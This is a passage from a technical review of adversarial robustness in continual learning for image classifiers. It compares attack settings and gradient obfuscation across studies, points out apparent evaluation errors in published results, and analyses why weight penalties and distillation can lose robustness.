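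Two laboratories can get different results from the same method on the same benchmark. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* reports 16.71% accuracy under AutoAttack for adversarially trained iCaRL on Split-CIFAR10 with 2,000 stored images. Cho and colleagues implemented the same combination, also with ResNet18, and measured 25.87%. The clean accuracies were much closer, at 60.36% and 57.78%. Reimplementation alone produced a nine-point gap, which is larger than many of the differences between methods, so comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies.

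### Attack settings

For the five studies that report accuracies or success rates under an epsilon limit, the settings are:

| Study and dataset | FGSM epsilon | PGD epsilon | PGD steps | PGD step size | AutoAttack epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues, both MNIST versions | 25/255 | 40/255 | Not reported | 2/255 | 20/255 |
| Ru and colleagues, Split-CIFAR100 | 4/255 | 4/255 | Not reported | 1/255 | 2/255 |
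| Ru and colleagues, Split-miniImageNet | 2/255 | 4/255 | Not reported | 1/255 | 2/255 |
| Cho and colleagues | Not used | 8/255 | 20 | Not reported for testing; 2/255 in training | 8/255 |
| Mi and colleagues | Not used | 8/255 | 20 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| Kim and Lee, Split-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.0075 | 0.3 |
| Kim and Lee, Split-CIFAR100 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 10 | 0.8/255 | 8/255 |
| Krukowski and colleagues, the four shared datasets | As Ru | As Ru | 100 | As Ru | As Ru |
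| Krukowski and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 2/255 | 100 | 4/255 | 2/255 |

Ru and colleagues list two numbers for PGD, ξ and δ, without defining either symbol. They also use ξ for the single step of FGSM, so the table above takes ξ as the step size and δ as epsilon. That choice matters for the *SHIELD* results.

**Epsilon** has the most direct effect. On a linear classifier, the amount an attack can shift the score is proportional to epsilon, so an attack at 2/255 can shift it a quarter as far as one at 8/255. Ru and colleagues use a quarter of the other studies' 8/255 for AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR100, and about a quarter of Kim and Lee's 0.3 on the MNIST datasets, though they describe their values as slightly smaller than usual.

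The researchers openly explain that they lowered epsilon because, at the usual values, every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness on a task after two or three more tasks. At the lower value, the advantage of their method became evident. A small epsilon is a legitimate choice, and the ranking at that epsilon may well be right. But they picked the value after seeing which values hid the difference, so their results are evidence about weak attacks only.

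### How far PGD can travel

In PGD, the number of steps times the step size limits how far any input value can move. If this product is smaller than epsilon, the attack may be unable to use its full perturbation budget.

Kim and Lee set the step size to epsilon divided by the number of steps, $K$. On Split-CIFAR100 that means ten steps of 0.8/255, which add up to exactly 8/255. An input value reaches the limit only if all ten steps push it the same way. If the sign of its gradient is reversed on $m$ of the steps, the final change is

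$$\frac{K-2m}{K}\,\varepsilon$$

If two of the ten steps go in the opposite direction, a pixel's value changes by only 4.8/255 overall, which is 60% of the attacker's 8/255 budget. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step so that it can correct its direction, but with this step size every correction reduces the total change it can reach.

Mi and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 with the same epsilon, 8/255. The steps total 40/255, which is five times epsilon and enough to cross the permitted range, from −8/255 to +8/255, two and a half times. If the first two steps go the wrong way, a pixel's perturbation is at −4/255. Reaching +8/255 then takes six steps, and 12 steps remain.

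Ru and colleagues do not report how many steps PGD took in their MNIST attacks, and the strength of the attack depends on that number. With a step size of 2/255, PGD needs at least 20 steps to reach 40/255. Ten steps would reach only 20/255, which is less than the 25/255 that FGSM covers in its single step. Krukowski and colleagues found no reported number and used 100 steps.

### What the attacker aims at

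Many task-incremental networks have a separate output head, or final layer, for each task. An attack can follow the gradient through the head for the correct task or through the scores for all classes, and the two methods produce different adversarial images. Suppose a picture of a bird scores 5.0 for bird, 3.0 for cat and 4.5 for truck, and the task is to tell birds from cats. The usual cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so an attack on all the scores puts about 4.5 times as much weight on truck as on cat. If the test then considers only bird and cat, the attack has mostly pushed the image toward a class the test ignores, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

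AutoAttack's DLR loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it is undefined for a head with two classes. Task-incremental Split-CIFAR10 uses two-class heads, so an AutoAttack score on it depends on how the researchers worked around this problem.

If the task identity isn't given at test time, the classifier may have to infer it, and an attacker can target that inference as well as the classification. The class-incremental version of *SHIELD* generates separate weights for each task, runs the image through every resulting network and uses the most confident prediction. An attack can succeed by changing the predicted class within the correct task or by making a wrong task's network the most confident. Attacks that use gradients only from the correct task's network leave the second route mostly untested. Krukowski and colleagues have the classifier infer the task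 after the attack, from the perturbed image, which is the realistic order.

Researchers must also choose whether to adapt the attack to the defence. A standard attack may fail because of some feature of the defence that a better-informed attacker would work around. Mi and colleagues tested their own method with an adaptive attack. The method shifts the network's scores during training so that attacked images of new classes push down the old classes less, and the adaptive attack applied the same shift while searching for adversarial images. It was weaker than the standard attack, especially for AutoAttack.

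That result is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against a determined attacker, who would use the stronger standard version. The relevant score takes the worse of the two results on each image. The shift is applied only during training, so the standard attack already followed the gradients of the classifier in use. Mi and colleagues' test with RayS is a better check for hidden weaknesses because RayS doesn't use gradients.

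### Gradient obfuscation

A gradient attack can fail against a fragile classifier if the gradient doesn't point towards the weakness. The two-input classifier from the discussion of FGSM shows how easily this happens. Its score was $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, and moving the cat by 0.1 on each input, to $(0.5,\ 0.4)$, changed the answer to "dog". Now multiply both weights by 1,000. Every input gets the same answer as before, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable. But the cat's score is now 300, and the gradient of the loss is

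$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{300}}\,(2000,\ -3000)$$

The fraction is about $10^{-130}$, far below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the computer rounds it to zero. FGSM then takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and leaves the picture unchanged. PGD does the same at every step, so adding steps doesn't help. The classifier would appear robust to both attacks on this input, although the change to $(0.5,\ 0.4)$ still works as an attack.

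High classifier confidence is one cause of gradient obfuscation. Others include operations such as rounding, which make the output change in small steps and stay constant between them, and randomness inside the classifier, which makes the gradient vary from one computation to the next. In the example, the gradient of the score $s$ is still large, so an attacker could follow that instead. AutoAttack includes the DLR loss and the Square attack to deal with gradient obfuscation.

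Gradient obfuscation is a real risk for continual learners because some of their defences act directly on the gradient. Input gradient regularization penalizes the size of the same loss gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. A network can reduce this penalty by becoming less sensitive to small changes, as intended, or by becoming so confident that the loss is flat around the training images. Mi and colleagues list gradient obfuscation as one of the two main problems of combining adversarial training with a buffer.

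### Three checks on attack strength

Some simple comparisons can show that an attack is too weak, without any knowledge of the classifier's true robustness:

- More PGD steps should not help the defender. Accuracy should fall as steps increase and then level off.
- PGD should leave no more accuracy than FGSM at the same epsilon, since it can search more carefully within the same limits.
- AutoAttack should leave no more accuracy than PGD at the same epsilon, since two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD.

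If a check fails, the attack that looked weaker found successful changes that the supposedly stronger one missed. Passing all three checks proves less, because every attack could have missed the same weakness. The second and third checks also require the same model and test images.

In Cho and colleagues' results, AutoAttack mostly leaves less accuracy than PGD, as expected of a stronger attack. On Split-CIFAR100 with 2,000 stored images, their own method keeps 17.04% accuracy under PGD-20 and 13.45% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstates the robustness by a few points. In two rows for Split-SVHN with 500 stored images, AutoAttack leaves slightly more accuracy than PGD, 19.07% against 18.27% and 22.45% against 21.77%. Random starting points might produce gaps this small, and taking the worse of the two attacks' results for each image would remove them.

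Kim and Lee's PGD narrowly fails the second check on Split-MNIST for two replay methods, succeeding less often than FGSM. Its success rate is 12.7% for GDumb and 14.9% for ER-ACE, compared with 13.1% and 15.5% for FGSM. AutoAttack succeeds on 15.0% and 18.8% of images on the same two models. PGD's short path is a likely cause, because FGSM always moves the full epsilon, while their PGD falls short of it whenever a gradient changes sign. Rerunning PGD with steps of, say, a tenth of epsilon would show whether step size explains the difference.

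The most revealing table to check is in the *SHIELD* paper. Krukowski and colleagues ran their own method but copied the scores for the competing methods from Ru and colleagues. These are the main rows for Rotated MNIST, with the nominal epsilon for each attack:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM, 25/255 | PGD, 40/255 | AutoAttack, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 32.3 | 20.4 | 9.9 | 14.1 |
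| EWC | 80.7 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| GEM | 96.7 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 11.9 |
| GPM | 97.1 | 65.9 | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| DGP | 98.1 | 78.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| *SHIELD* | 95.62 | 83.82 | 92.94 | 85.64 |
| *SHIELD* with Interval MixUp | 98.32 | 83.03 | 97.88 | 82.91 |

GEM, a replay method, uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on earlier tasks. Ru and colleagues' own method, DGP, extends GPM. Interval MixUp trains *SHIELD* on blends of two images.

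PGD has the largest epsilon in the table, yet accuracy is higher under PGD than under FGSM in every row except plain fine-tuning. For EWC, GEM, GPM and DGP, the difference is between two and six points. Too few steps could explain most of it, because ten steps of 2/255 would reach only 20/255, compared with 25/255 for FGSM. Obfuscated gradients could have a similar effect. Increasing the number of steps to 100 would distinguish between these explanations, since accuracy should fall well below the FGSM score if too few steps were the cause.

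### GEM under PGD and AutoAttack

GEM's drop in accuracy from 76.5% under PGD to 11.9% under AutoAttack is far too large for the same explanation. AutoAttack's nominal epsilon is half of PGD's, and FGSM, which certainly reaches 25/255, still leaves GEM at 74.4%. GEM drops similarly on Permuted MNIST, from 75.5% to 12.1%, but not on Split-CIFAR100, where it scores 19.4% under PGD and 21.2% under AutoAttack.

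Ru and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure of GEM under a strong attack. Combining their backward transfer scores with the final average accuracies gives the mean accuracy on each task just after the network learns it, which is about 84% under PGD and 78% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks is only about 6 points at that stage, and it grows to about 65 points as the network learns further tasks.

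One possibility is that gradient obfuscation develops during later training. GEM keeps the loss low on its stored images but does not constrain the loss gradient around them, so gradients near old images could become misleading for attacks while clean accuracy stays high. In that case, 11.9% is close to the true figure and 76.5% is far too high.

The other possible explanation is a fault in the evaluation. Every task has its own first layer, and an AutoAttack run that used the newest task's layer for all ten tasks would also show high accuracy on each task just after it was learned and much lower accuracy later. If that happened, the 11.9% figure is wrong and GEM may be fairly robust.

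Measuring clean accuracy within the AutoAttack run would test the second explanation, because accuracy would be far below 96.7% if the run used the wrong layer. If clean accuracy matches that figure, the separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help narrow down the first explanation. If accuracy collapsed under APGD-CE, which uses the same loss as ordinary PGD, that would suggest PGD was badly configured. If only the DLR loss or Square broke the model, the problem would be the cross-entropy gradients. Until someone runs these tests, neither of GEM's scores on the MNIST datasets is a reliable estimate of its robustness.

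### *SHIELD* under FGSM and PGD

*SHIELD*'s PGD score on Rotated MNIST is puzzling. With Interval MixUp, its accuracy is 97.88% under PGD with a nominal epsilon of 40/255, almost the same as its clean accuracy, but 83.03% under FGSM with a smaller epsilon. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM scores to a mismatch between the epsilon of the attack and the epsilon used in training.

On the MNIST datasets, *SHIELD* trained with an epsilon of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, but faced FGSM at 25/255, which is a large mismatch. PGD at 40/255 would be even further from the training value and should do more damage than FGSM, not less. The paper also tests FGSM at different strengths, but this doesn't show the effect of the mismatch because the test stops at twice the training epsilon, about 5/255.

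A simpler explanation is that PGD ran with the two undefined numbers swapped. In their TinyImageNet experiment, Krukowski and colleagues call δ the step size and give it a value larger than epsilon. If they read Ru and colleagues' MNIST settings the same way, PGD had an epsilon of 2/255 and a step size of 40/255. Each step would overshoot epsilon, and the projection would pull the perturbation back to 2/255, which is within the range *SHIELD* trained on.

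The results for HNET support this reading. HNET is a comparison model that generates its weights in the same way as *SHIELD* but is not trained against attacks. On Permuted MNIST in the class-incremental setting, it scores 93.97% on clean images, 12.02% under FGSM and 3.96% under AutoAttack, yet 89.16% under PGD. An undefended network that loses most of its accuracy after one FGSM step of 25/255 should not stay accurate after 100 PGD steps with a limit of 40/255, though it could easily do so if the limit were 2/255.

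*SHIELD* also reports a sweep from 0 to 200 PGD steps, in which accuracy falls early and then stays level. It therefore passes the first check, but the sweep keeps epsilon fixed, and accuracy would level off in the same way if that epsilon were too small.

Swapped numbers do not explain the scores of *SHIELD* without Interval MixUp on Split-miniImageNet, which are 53.08% under FGSM and 56.22% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Both attacks nominally used the training epsilon of 2/255, so the listed settings show no mismatch that would explain the gap. The FGSM score averages three runs and the AutoAttack score two, but the three-point gap is several times the reported spread between runs. FGSM may have run at a larger epsilon than the table of settings lists, or AutoAttack may have failed on images where FGSM succeeded.

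The quickest test is to save the attacked images and measure the largest change to any input value, which requires no new training. If the PGD images on Rotated MNIST differ from the originals by at most 2/255, the numbers were swapped. Running all three attacks at one epsilon would then show whether any anomaly remains. *SHIELD*'s lead over DGP under PGD (92.94% against 82.6%) may reflect a weaker attack. The AutoAttack results (85.64% against 81.6%) are the fairer comparison, although the two methods also use different networks.

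### Two columns in the wrong order

Krukowski and colleagues also swapped the clean and FGSM accuracy columns when they copied Ru and colleagues' Split-CIFAR100 scores. In the original table, all eight methods are more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Plain fine-tuning, for example, scores 46.5% under attack and 19.4% without one. Krukowski and colleagues explain in their supplement that they assumed the columns were in the wrong order.

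They swapped the accuracies but not the backward transfer scores. The mean accuracy just after learning shows that both should have been swapped. Swapping both gives all eight methods a clean accuracy between 69% and 73% on newly learned tasks, which is plausible for eight versions of one network. Swapping only the accuracies gives a range of 67% to 91%, with plain fine-tuning highest.

Ru and colleagues write that DGP is slightly worse than GPM on clean Split-CIFAR100 images. This is evidence against the exchange, because it matches the original order (48.0% and 53.7%) and contradicts the new one (67.2% and 58.2%), but they may have written the sentence from the mislabelled table. The AutoAttack and PGD columns are unaffected, so they are the better basis for comparing methods on this dataset.

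## Classifiers trained without any defence

If protection against forgetting affects robustness by itself, the effect should appear in classifiers trained without a defence against attacks. Researchers who attacked undefended classifiers trained with continual-learning methods found them easy to fool, but undefended classifiers trained in the ordinary way are easy to fool too. The question is therefore whether continual-learning methods make classifiers easier to fool than ordinary training does.

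### Eight methods on handwritten digits

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues published the first broad test in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They trained classifiers on MNIST digits with eight methods, using 20 random seeds for each. The methods were EWC, online EWC, SI, XdG, LwF, DGR, DGR with distillation, and iCaRL. Online EWC keeps one running penalty for all past tasks. XdG (context-dependent gating) is a form of parameter isolation that switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task.

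The first seven methods learned five tasks of two digits in the task-incremental setting and also took a domain-incremental test. Only iCaRL took a class-incremental test, starting with two digits and adding one at a time. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and, except in the domain-incremental test, Carlini–Wagner. Each had an untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, and a targeted version, which aims for a particular one. These are the published task-incremental figures:

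| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM | FGSM, targeted | PGD | PGD, targeted | Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 98.5 | 23.6 | 32.0 | 63.1 | 83.8 | 98.5 | 77.6 |
| Online EWC | 98.2 | 18.9 | 33.2 | 59.3 | 83.0 | 98.6 | 84.4 |
| SI | 87.8 | 23.2 | 35.8 | 62.8 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 68.8 |
| XdG | 84.7 | 32.3 | 36.9 | 84.7 | 66.6 | 84.7 | 66.6 |
| LwF | 99.4 | 14.0 | 34.8 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 83.4 |
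| DGR | 99.5 | 53.3 | 34.2 | 81.1 | 92.3 | 99.5 | 82.9 |
| DGR with distillation | 99.5 | 22.5 | 31.0 | 65.1 | 90.5 | 99.5 | 84.2 |

EWC has a clean accuracy of 78.6% in the domain-incremental setting, with untargeted-attack entries of 0.0 for FGSM and 4.4 for PGD. iCaRL has a clean accuracy of 90.4% in the class-incremental setting, with untargeted-attack entries of 0.5 for FGSM, 3.7 for PGD and 0.1 for Carlini–Wagner.

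### Accuracy lost or accuracy left

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues describe all the attack entries as reductions in accuracy. That fits the Carlini–Wagner entry for EWC, where a fall of 98.5 points from 98.5% means the network misclassified every image. But the domain-incremental entries make sense only as the accuracy left after the attack. If they were reductions, an entry of 0.0 would mean that FGSM had no effect on an undefended network in any run, yet the study concludes that attacks succeed in every setting.

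The iCaRL entries must also be the accuracy remaining after each attack. The entry for the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack is 10.0, which is the accuracy iCaRL would have if the attack made it classify every image as the target digit, because about a tenth of the images already show that digit.

The FGSM and PGD entries in the task-incremental table are harder to interpret, because the table may mix accuracy remaining after an attack with accuracy lost to it. A targeted attack should leave more accuracy than an untargeted one, and so remove less, because it is more restricted and pushes images of the target class towards the right answer. For both FGSM and PGD, the targeted entry is higher than the untargeted one for six of the seven methods, which suggests that these entries are accuracy remaining. For Carlini–Wagner, the targeted entry is lower for all seven methods, which suggests that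 those entries are accuracy lost.

This ambiguity can reverse a ranking. The untargeted FGSM entry is 53.3 for DGR and 14.0 for LwF. If these are losses, DGR is the most fragile of the seven methods and LwF the most robust. If they are the accuracy left, the two switch places.

The study also does not report an epsilon, so even a correct reading would not show how strong the attacks were. This matters most for Carlini–Wagner, which should eventually fool almost any classifier when the size of the change is not capped. An accuracy of zero is therefore not a sign of unusual weakness. The size of the changes the attack needed would be the informative result.

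### Two methods that behaved like plain fine-tuning

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues trained their models with the code and settings from *Three scenarios for continual learning*, and they describe their clean accuracies as in line with the originals. In the task-incremental setting, five of the seven methods are within one percentage point of the original results. The other two are SI, which scored 87.8% compared with 99.09% originally, and XdG, which scored 84.7% compared with 99.10%. Both performed about as well as plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting and reached 87.19% in the original experiments. Joint training reached 99.66% in those experiments.

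The domain-incremental results add to the doubt about XdG. The method needs the task's identity to choose which units to switch off, but that identity isn't available in this setting, so the original study left XdG out. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues still report a clean accuracy of 67.0% for it, close to SI's 66.3%. If the gates weren't working, the XdG figures are for an ordinary fine-tuned network and provide no evidence about parameter isolation. XdG's PGD entries also match its Carlini–Wagner entries for both untargeted and targeted attacks, which could be a copying error.

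Even the domain-incremental tasks are uncertain, because one passage describes them as permuted MNIST and another as two tasks of five digits each. The second description fits the scores better, since SI reached 95.33% on permuted MNIST in the original experiments. The targeted FGSM entries for five of the seven methods are also about 19, close to the 20% accuracy that would remain if the attack made the classifier assign every image to the same one of five classes.

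The study shows that attacks can fool these continual learners. Because it has no joint-training control and no deliberate run of plain fine-tuning, it can't establish that the methods used to reduce forgetting cause this vulnerability.

### Whether older tasks are easier to attack

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues also report that tasks learned long ago are easier to attack than recent ones, based on plots of accuracy by task, averaged over ten runs. They warn that an attacker could create "false memories" of the older tasks.

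One explanation is ordinary forgetting at an early stage. In a linear classifier, for example, later training can bring the scores of old images closer to zero without changing their predicted labels. Clean accuracy then stays the same, but a smaller attack can change a label. If this explanation is right, better protection against forgetting should make old tasks harder to attack.

The digits are another possible explanation. Some pairs are easier to confuse than others, and if the pairs always arrive in the same order, the oldest task always contains the same two digits. Shuffling the order, or attacking a jointly trained network pair by pair, would separate the effect of a task's age from that of its digits.

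Mi and colleagues avoid this problem because their forgetting score compares accuracy on each task with earlier accuracy on the same task. In their task-incremental experiment, an undefended ER model with 5,120 stored images lost an average of 0.71 points of clean accuracy on earlier tasks. Under PGD-20, it lost 21.83 points on the same tasks, though the loss varied widely between runs. Later training had removed most of the model's limited robustness on those tasks.

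But the newest task was no safer by the end. Final accuracy under attack averaged 0.06% over five tasks, so accuracy on the newest was at most 0.3%. The whole network had become easy to attack, not just on old tasks. This fits Kim and Lee's finding on MNIST that the loss becomes steeper as training stages accumulate.

### The floor effect

Mi and colleagues trained undefended models on Split-CIFAR10 that can be compared directly with joint training and plain fine-tuning. This table includes X-DER, a later extension of DER.

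| Undefended model (stored images) | Class-incremental, clean (%) | Class-incremental, PGD-20 (%) | Task-incremental, clean (%) | Task-incremental, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 91.81 | 0.00 | 98.17 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.66 | 5.17 | 66.84 | 4.44 |
| ER (200) | 48.80 | 0.27 | 92.89 | 0.01 |
| ER (5,120) | 83.34 | 0.08 | 96.84 | 0.06 |
| DER (200) | 62.71 | 0.01 | 91.32 | 0.09 |
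| DER (5,120) | 83.99 | 0.07 | 95.67 | 0.05 |
| DER++ (200) | 65.55 | 0.24 | 92.11 | 0.22 |
| DER++ (5,120) | 85.74 | 1.51 | 96.13 | 0.82 |
| X-DER (200) | 60.96 | 0.00 | 94.33 | 0.13 |
| X-DER (5,120) | 69.93 | 0.21 | 96.94 | 0.13 |

Robustness can collapse without replay, since joint training keeps 0.00% without any continual-learning method. In the class-incremental setting, plain fine-tuning keeps 5.17% and no replay method keeps more than 1.51%, but this difference doesn't by itself show that protection against forgetting destroys robustness.

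The fine-tuned network's advantage probably comes from a single task. Its 5.17% average over five tasks would result from about 26% accuracy on the last task and 0% on the other four. It is unclear why accuracy on the last task would stay that high. Having only two classes to choose between isn't enough to explain it, because the joint model has the same choice in the task-incremental setting and still scores 0%. Intensive training on two classes may have made the network so confident that its gradients were a poor guide for PGD. Running AutoAttack would help test this.

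The differences among the other models are too small to rank them. When an attack is strong enough to fool every model on almost every image, all the scores bunch together near zero, even if some models were much harder to fool than others. This is a floor effect. The linear classifier shows how it arises. For that classifier, the smallest epsilon that changes the answer is

$$\varepsilon_{\min}(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

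where $s(x)$ is the score and the $w_i$ are the weights. The cat in the earlier example had a score of 0.3, and the absolute weights added up to 5, so any epsilon above 0.06 was enough. A deep network has no such simple formula, but each correctly classified image still has its own smallest successful change.

An epsilon of 8/255 is useful for testing adversarially trained models, but it is too large to compare undefended ones. Suppose fooling one model takes a perturbation of 1/255 on every image, and fooling another takes 4/255. Both would score 0% at 8/255 despite this fourfold difference, whereas at 2/255 the first would score 0% and the second 100%.

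In Mi and colleagues' table, where 0.01% is one of 10,000 test images, ER with 200 stored images correctly classified about 27 images under attack, and DER classified one. A stronger attack might have caused errors on these images too. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* reports that undefended iCaRL kept 1.00% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on CIFAR-100, but AutoAttack reduced both figures to 0.00%.

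### What would show that protection causes vulnerability

The claim that methods against forgetting make classifiers easier to attack depends on four premises:

1. Undefended continual learners are vulnerable.
2. They are more vulnerable than the same network trained jointly on the same classes.
3. The gap remains when the models are equally accurate on clean images.
4. The protection against forgetting causes the gap, and not something else about training in sequence.

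The experiments above support the first premise well. Testing whether continual learners are more vulnerable than joint models requires a jointly trained control and accuracy measured under a strong attack at each of several small epsilons. At larger epsilons, the accuracy of both models could fall to near zero, which would hide even a large difference in robustness.

Because forgetting changes which images a model gets right, the comparison should use models with similar clean accuracy and score them on the test images that all of them classify correctly. To isolate the cause, researchers would also need to vary only the strength of the protection against forgetting, such as the size of the weight penalty.

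Mi and colleagues' task-incremental results come close to two of these controls. Clean accuracy is 98.17% for joint training, 96.94% for X-DER and 96.84% for ER with the larger buffer. All three models score below 0.2% when attacked at 8/255, but attacks at 1/255 or 2/255 might have separated them.

### Studies with some of the controls

Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, report accuracy under attack well above zero, but only because their attack was weak. They used PGD with epsilon at about 8/255 and four steps of about 2/255, which leaves no room to correct a wrong step. On Split-CIFAR10, their undefended ER model with 200 stored images had a clean accuracy of 49.50%, close to the 48.80% of Mi and colleagues' model. Kwon and Kim's model kept 13.15% accuracy under their attack, while Mi and colleagues'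 model kept 0.27% under PGD-20.

Across seven undefended methods with buffers of 200 and 500 images, Kwon and Kim's accuracies under attack range from 10.02% to 18.20%. They rise with clean accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89, so methods that remember more also give more correct answers under attack. The share of correct answers that the attack overturns points the other way:

| Undefended method (stored images) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%), calculated |
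|---|---|---|---|
| GEM (200) | 29.75 | 11.44 | 62 |
| ER (200) | 49.50 | 13.15 | 73 |
| DER++ (200) | 62.57 | 16.48 | 74 |
| DER++ (500) | 73.50 | 17.21 | 77 |

The models differ too much in clean accuracy for the third and fourth columns to show reliably whether protection against forgetting helps or harms. It appears to help in the third column and to harm in the fourth.

Kwon and Kim also tested whether class imbalance, which replay creates by mixing a few old images with many new ones, lowers robustness by itself. They trained a tiny network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, once with balanced classes and once with a ratio of one to nine. After ordinary training, both networks classified every clean point correctly. Accuracy under attack was 43.6% with balanced classes and 46.2% with unbalanced ones. Imbalance did no harm here, which is evidence against it as a general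 cause of vulnerability in undefended models, though one toy problem can't rule out an effect on images.

*Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)* (Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2024) has the closest results to the missing curves. It plots accuracy against epsilon for fifteen class-incremental methods trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 stored images. MEMO, which adds specialized layers for new tasks and shares the rest, had the best clean accuracy, at 80.60% in the nine-task version, but did worst under attack.

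Not all methods fit the pattern expected if remembering more made a classifier more fragile. iCaRL was also among the more vulnerable methods, even though its clean accuracy was only 69.25%. PODNet, a distillation method, was more accurate at 72.41% and resisted attacks better.

The attacked images used for these curves came from an earlier paper and were apparently the same for every model. The curves may therefore overstate a model's robustness to an attacker with access to its weights. The fifteen methods are ten existing ones and five versions of ADRM, so joint training isn't among them.

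Kim and Lee's results include GDumb, a rough substitute for joint training that trains a fresh network on the images in its buffer and so never learns the tasks in sequence. On Split-MNIST, AutoAttack succeeded on 15.0% of the images GDumb had classified correctly, compared with 18.8% for ER-ACE and 17.6% for ER-AML, two replay methods that do learn in sequence. GDumb had the highest rate on Split-CIFAR100, at 96.8%, compared with 86.2% for ER-ACE and 83.5% for ER-AML. Sequential training with replay therefore had no consistent effect, and differences in clean accuracy could explain the gap on either dataset.

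## Weight penalties and distillation

Undefended classifiers have almost no robustness to lose. Adversarial training gives them some, which a continual learner then has to keep. Cho, Lee and Kim added adversarial training to several continual-learning methods in *Class Incremental Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), an earlier version of their 2025 paper. Adversarial training made the network more robust on each new task, but robust accuracy on earlier tasks fell as the network learned more tasks.

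Weight penalties and distillation may not prevent this, because they usually measure closeness to the earlier network on clean images only.

### Keeping the answer and losing the robustness

Take a classifier with one input $x$ and two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its margin, the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, is

$$m(x) = a + b(x - x_0)$$

The answer is right when the margin is positive. The old task has a single training point, $x_0$, and training on it ends with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The margin is then 1 everywhere, so no change to the input can alter the answer.

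EWC needs the Fisher information of each weight. If $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability of the right answer, the Fisher information of a weight $w$ at one input is

$$F_w = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

The derivative of the margin with respect to $a$ is 1. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $x - x_0$, which is zero at the only training point. Since $p$ is 0.73, $F_a$ is 0.197 and $F_b$ is 0. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring, which here anchors $a$ but not $b$.

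If the next task moves $b$ from 0 to 20, the penalty stays at zero, the margin at $x_0$ stays at 1, and accuracy on the old task stays at 100%. But at $x_0 - 0.1$ the margin is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the answer is wrong. Any move of more than 0.05 in that direction flips the answer, so the classifier has lost nearly all its robustness even though its clean scores show no forgetting. Distillation at $x_0$ does not prevent this either, because the old and new networks both output 0.73 there.

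Computing the same quantities at an attacked input changes this. At $x_0 - 0.1$ the derivative for $b$ is −0.1, so $F_b$ is $0.197 \times 0.01 = 0.00197$. That looks negligible, but moving $b$ by 20 now adds a penalty of

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \times 0.00197 \times 20^2 \approx 0.39\lambda$$

Lowering $a$ by 2 would incur the same penalty and have the same effect at that input, taking the margin from 1 to −1. Distillation at $x_0 - 0.1$ would compare an old output of 0.73 with a new output of 0.27, and its loss would rise from 0.58 to 1.04.

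Using attacked inputs does not fully solve the problem. If $b$ had already been 20 at the end of the old task, the penalty would have preserved that weakness. An attack on the old network may also miss the direction in which the new network becomes weak.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is also a problem. It falls from 0.197 at a margin of 1 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so EWC protects weights least where the network is most confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies vanishing gradients as a reason EWC underestimates the importance of weights even without an attacker. Attacked inputs might help with this problem too, since an attack reduces the margin and so can increase $p(1-p)$.

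### Whether clean images can carry robustness

Real training sets have thousands of points, which restrict the network more than $x_0$ alone does. If the old task had also included a point at $x_0 + 0.5$, moving $b$ to 20 would have raised the margin there from 1 to 11, and both EWC and distillation would have penalized the change. Varied images therefore protect the slope in directions where the images differ, but an attacker can also use directions where they hardly differ.

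Studies of ordinary distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy a robust "teacher", have reached different conclusions about how much this matters. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student can inherit a large amount of robustness from clean images alone, but *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. It proposes aligning the student's input gradients with the teacher's, which in the one-dimensional example would amount to protecting $b$ directly.

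Transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is retrained on another, is closer to continual learning. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained a network adversarially on half of CIFAR-100's classes, then retrained only its last layer on clean images of the other half. Accuracy on the new classes under PGD-20 at an epsilon of 8/255 was 15.86%, compared with 0.00% when the initial network was trained ordinarily.

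Shafahi and colleagues found that robustness came mostly from a network's earlier layers. When they retrained progressively more of a robust network on clean images, its robustness held at first and then dropped suddenly. To preserve robustness when retraining the whole network, still using only clean images, they penalized changes in the features just before the last layer, an idea borrowed from LwF.

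So clean images can be enough, at least over one change of dataset. But Shafahi and colleagues distilled many features per image, whereas LwF distils class probabilities. After a first task with two classes, these amount to one number per image, which leaves the network much more room to change. Shafahi and colleagues were also mainly concerned with robustness on the new dataset, while a continual learner has to stay robust on the old one.

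### Why attacked images push old classes down

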